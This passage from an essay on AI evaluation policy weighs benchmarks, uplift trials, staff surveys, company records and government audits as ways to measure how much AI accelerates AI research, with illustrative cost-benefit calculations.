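Survey respondents were told to ignore other uses of the money, so the 25 who answered favourably didn't necessarily think the grants were the best use of it. Daniel Kokotajlo still considered the alternatives, and thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had a better option.

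The survey also concerned AI capabilities in general. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmark proposals followed in November 2023 and targeted AI that could replace people in major professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. A respondent could easily have supported the programme because of the first two targets. The call excluded proposals whose main aim was to design better agents, which removed one way the programme might have accelerated AI development.

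The programme had made grants worth $25 million by July 2024. In its next call for proposals, in 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that British and American government institutes had already used some of the resulting benchmarks to test models before release. That is a greater benefit than many benchmarks achieve. Open Philanthropy listed AI research first among the capabilities it wanted to test, but it also offered money for the science of evaluation and for better outside access to AI systems. It warned that some existing tests were already close to saturation.

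### What one more benchmark adds

The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the best alternative it displaces. Grants in the $25 million programme usually ranged from $0.3 million to $3 million. METR's investigation at Anthropic took about $110,000 worth of evaluators' time at $100 an hour, so $25 million would pay for more than 200 investigations of that size. But access and people limit this kind of work more than money does, because no funder can buy 200 companies' consent and there aren't enough experienced investigators.

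A new benchmark also adds less when many others exist. Suppose five benchmarks each estimate how close AI is to doing research unaided, on a scale from 0 to 100. All five use tidy tasks with automatic graders, which gives them a shared error of 20 points. Each has another 20 points of error of its own. Averaging them reduces only the separate errors:

typical error = √(20² + 20²/5) ≈ 21.9 points

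A sixth benchmark of the same kind would reduce the error to 21.6 points. A less accurate method could help much more if its errors were unrelated to those of the benchmarks. For example, if a survey or trial estimated the same quantity with an error of 30 points, combining it with the five benchmarks, weighted by accuracy, would reduce the error to 17.7 points. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever benchmarks share a weakness.

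The harm from an extra benchmark may not shrink so quickly. A developer that already has five scores to tune against gains little from a sixth, but if it buys training environments by the thousands, it can still train on another hundred well-made tasks.

A new benchmark is more useful if it covers something that existing ones miss. OpenRSI, a research group preparing an "OpenRSI Index", plans to let agents train models on a far larger scale than RSI Bench allows. One attempt at its sample tasks takes 18,432 H100-hours for pre-training, 20,864 for post-training and 5,815 for image generation, compared with at most 12 for a task in RSI Bench. The group also plans to score agents against the human method they started from, which would make the results easier to interpret.

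The larger scale is expensive. At $3 an hour, an attempt at the pre-training task would cost about $55,000. Testing 13 models three times on just these three tasks would cost about $5.3 million, slightly more than the single training run that worried Habryka. A successful agent would also have found a better way to train a fairly large model, and OpenRSI aims to keep its platforms and tools open. Evaluators could learn something new from the benchmark, but it could also speed up AI research much more than another set of small tasks would.

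### Comparing the methods

The costs below are examples from the research so far, and they leave out the time of permanent staff unless stated.

| Method | Quantity captured | Main error | Access needed | Expense | How it could speed up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Task success | Tidy tasks differ from real research, and models may have trained on them | Released models | Grants of $0.3–3 million to build; under $5,000 of chip time to run RSI Bench on one model | Developers train on the tasks, tune to the score or use it in automated search |
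| Private benchmark | Task success | Outsiders can't check the tasks, which are still tidy | Released models, and a way to stop developers keeping the tasks | As for a public one, plus regular new tasks | Developers tune to repeated scores, or tasks leak |
| Uplift trial | Labour speed-up | People hold back work they don't want to do without AI | Skilled people willing to take part | About $74,000 in pay for METR's 2025 trial | Very little, unless organisers publish recordings |
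| Staff survey | Labour speed-up, as staff perceive it | People misjudge the gain or read the question differently | Staff who will answer | About 22 hours of staff time for 130 people | A high figure encourages investors and rivals |
| Company records | AI's share of research, spending and computing power | Counts such as lines of code overstate the gain | The company's accounts and logs | Mostly staff time | Details show rivals where to spend |
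| Outside investigation | Overall speed-up and its likely causes | The result depends on how analysts build the index, and evidence on causes is thin | The company's consent, or a law | About $110,000 of evaluators' time at Anthropic | Findings reveal methods that work |

Both kinds of benchmark measure only task success, and both are expensive to build. The methods that come closest to measuring overall speed-up or feedback strength require access to a company, but they are cheap for anyone who has it. The best choice therefore depends heavily on whether the evaluator has that access.

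### A small outside evaluator

For example, an evaluator might have $1 million to spend over a year and no access to any company's records. It could build another public benchmark of research tasks. Or it could pay AI researchers to work with successive generations of models, and measure how much more they get done with each one. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose one important decision, such as whether a government intervenes in time, would be worth $100 million more with the right information. The benchmark has a 1.5% chance of supplying that information and the trial has a 3% chance, because the trial gives more direct evidence about feedback strength. The benchmark brings powerful AI forward by 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes, and the trial by a tenth of that. A day of preparation now is worth $50 million, and a later day is worth twice as much.

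The benchmark's expected benefit is $1.5 million, and its price is $1 million. If r is −0.2, its acceleration harm is 0.01 × 1.4 × $50 million, or $0.7 million, so it does slightly more harm than good. The net value of each project is:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 | r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New public benchmark | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| Trial with successive models | $2.0 million | $1.97 million | $1.93 million |

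Whether the benchmark is worth building depends on r, which nobody knows. But the trial is better in every column, even where acceleration does no harm, so an evaluator in this position could correctly choose the trial over the benchmark without settling the argument about acceleration.

The result depends on the guess that the trial is twice as likely to change the decision. If both projects were equally likely to change it and r were 0.5, they would be equally good. A team of excellent benchmark engineers who had never run a trial might well do better with a benchmark. They could also have experts attempt RSI Bench's tasks, which would give developers no new tasks to train on.

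The results also depend on the value of a day. At $1 billion a day and r = −0.2, the benchmark would cause $14 million of acceleration harm and the trial $1.4 million. The trial would still be worth doing, but its net value would be only $0.6 million. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within a year might value a day far more highly, and should then check carefully that even the trial reveals nothing useful to developers.

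A small evaluator should also try to arrange an investigation inside a company. METR's investigation at Anthropic took few enough people that quite a small organisation could manage one, although an evaluator with less standing would probably get worse terms.

### A frontier company

A frontier company already has the records, so the main drawbacks are the staff time and the risk of helping rivals. Three employees might spend three months working out how the company divides its research spending and computing power. At $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $156,000, which is trivial compared with a research budget of billions.

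The company will probably build internal tests of research skill anyway, so those tests shouldn't count as a contribution to safety merely because they also measure something dangerous. The company should be judged on what it does beyond its commercial interest, such as publishing AI's share of research spending or letting outsiders check its estimate of the speed-up.

Companies can also run an experiment that nobody else can. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. When the wait ends, a company could give the new model to a random half of its research teams, and to the other half two weeks later. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much a better model affects research, which is the least-known part of the feedback loop.

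Suppose, again for illustration, that 40 teams take part and the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of about two. Comparing 20 teams with the other 20 would give an error of roughly 25%. The company would easily detect a doubling of output from the new model, but a 20% gain could be luck. Repeating the experiment with four successive models would cut the error to about 12%, provided the gain from each model was similar.

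Two weeks is short for research, so independent judges would have to rate partly finished work, ideally without knowing which model each team used. Teams also share code, and a team without the new model could benefit from another team's results. A longer wait would reduce both problems.

An advantage of this experiment is that it slows AI research slightly instead of speeding it up. Half the teams get the better model later than they otherwise would, so *a* in the formula is negative. The delay also slows the company's own progress, so a company in a close race may refuse. But if a company has already accepted a 14-day wait for every team, the experiment would add only two more weeks for half of them.

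The company could publish the measured gain without describing the model or the teams' methods. A single percentage would help rivals much less than the details Anthropic redacted from METR's report, although a large gain might encourage them to rely more on AI.

### A government

A government, unlike an evaluator, can act on what it learns from companies' confidential records if it has the legal power and is willing to use it. How useful the records are depends largely on that willingness.

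Consider again the company that could delay a risky model for $1 billion, where a realistic test would save society $230 million on average if someone acted on the result. Suppose that collecting confidential records from five companies costs $20 million a year, including the companies' own time, and that the records work as well as that test for one such decision a year. If the government is certain to act on the warning, the records are easily worth collecting. If there is a one in four chance that it would act, they are still worth about $58 million. The scheme breaks even when the chance is about one in eleven. A government less likely to act than that should first work on gaining the power to act, or on deciding when it would use that power.

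Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development suggests what such powers might look like. Its proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full RSI. A government that passed such a law would need company records and people inside the companies who could interpret them.

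Confidential records would speed up AI research very little unless they leaked. A leak could be serious because officials would hold several companies' figures in one place. Officials could limit the damage by collecting only spending shares and rates of progress, and leaving the details of techniques with the auditors.

A single government's records wouldn't be enough for an international agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter from staff at the leading AI companies, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. In that case, each country would have to convince the other that it was keeping the agreement, but neither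 is likely to open its companies' accounts to the other.

Unlike the other methods, public benchmarks let anyone with access to a released model run the test and get roughly the same score, without trusting the company or its government. The score provides little evidence about unreleased models, so a benchmark couldn't verify an agreement by itself. But a government that expects to negotiate has a better reason than a small evaluator to pay for a few well-maintained public tests, and it can also afford to pay for company records.
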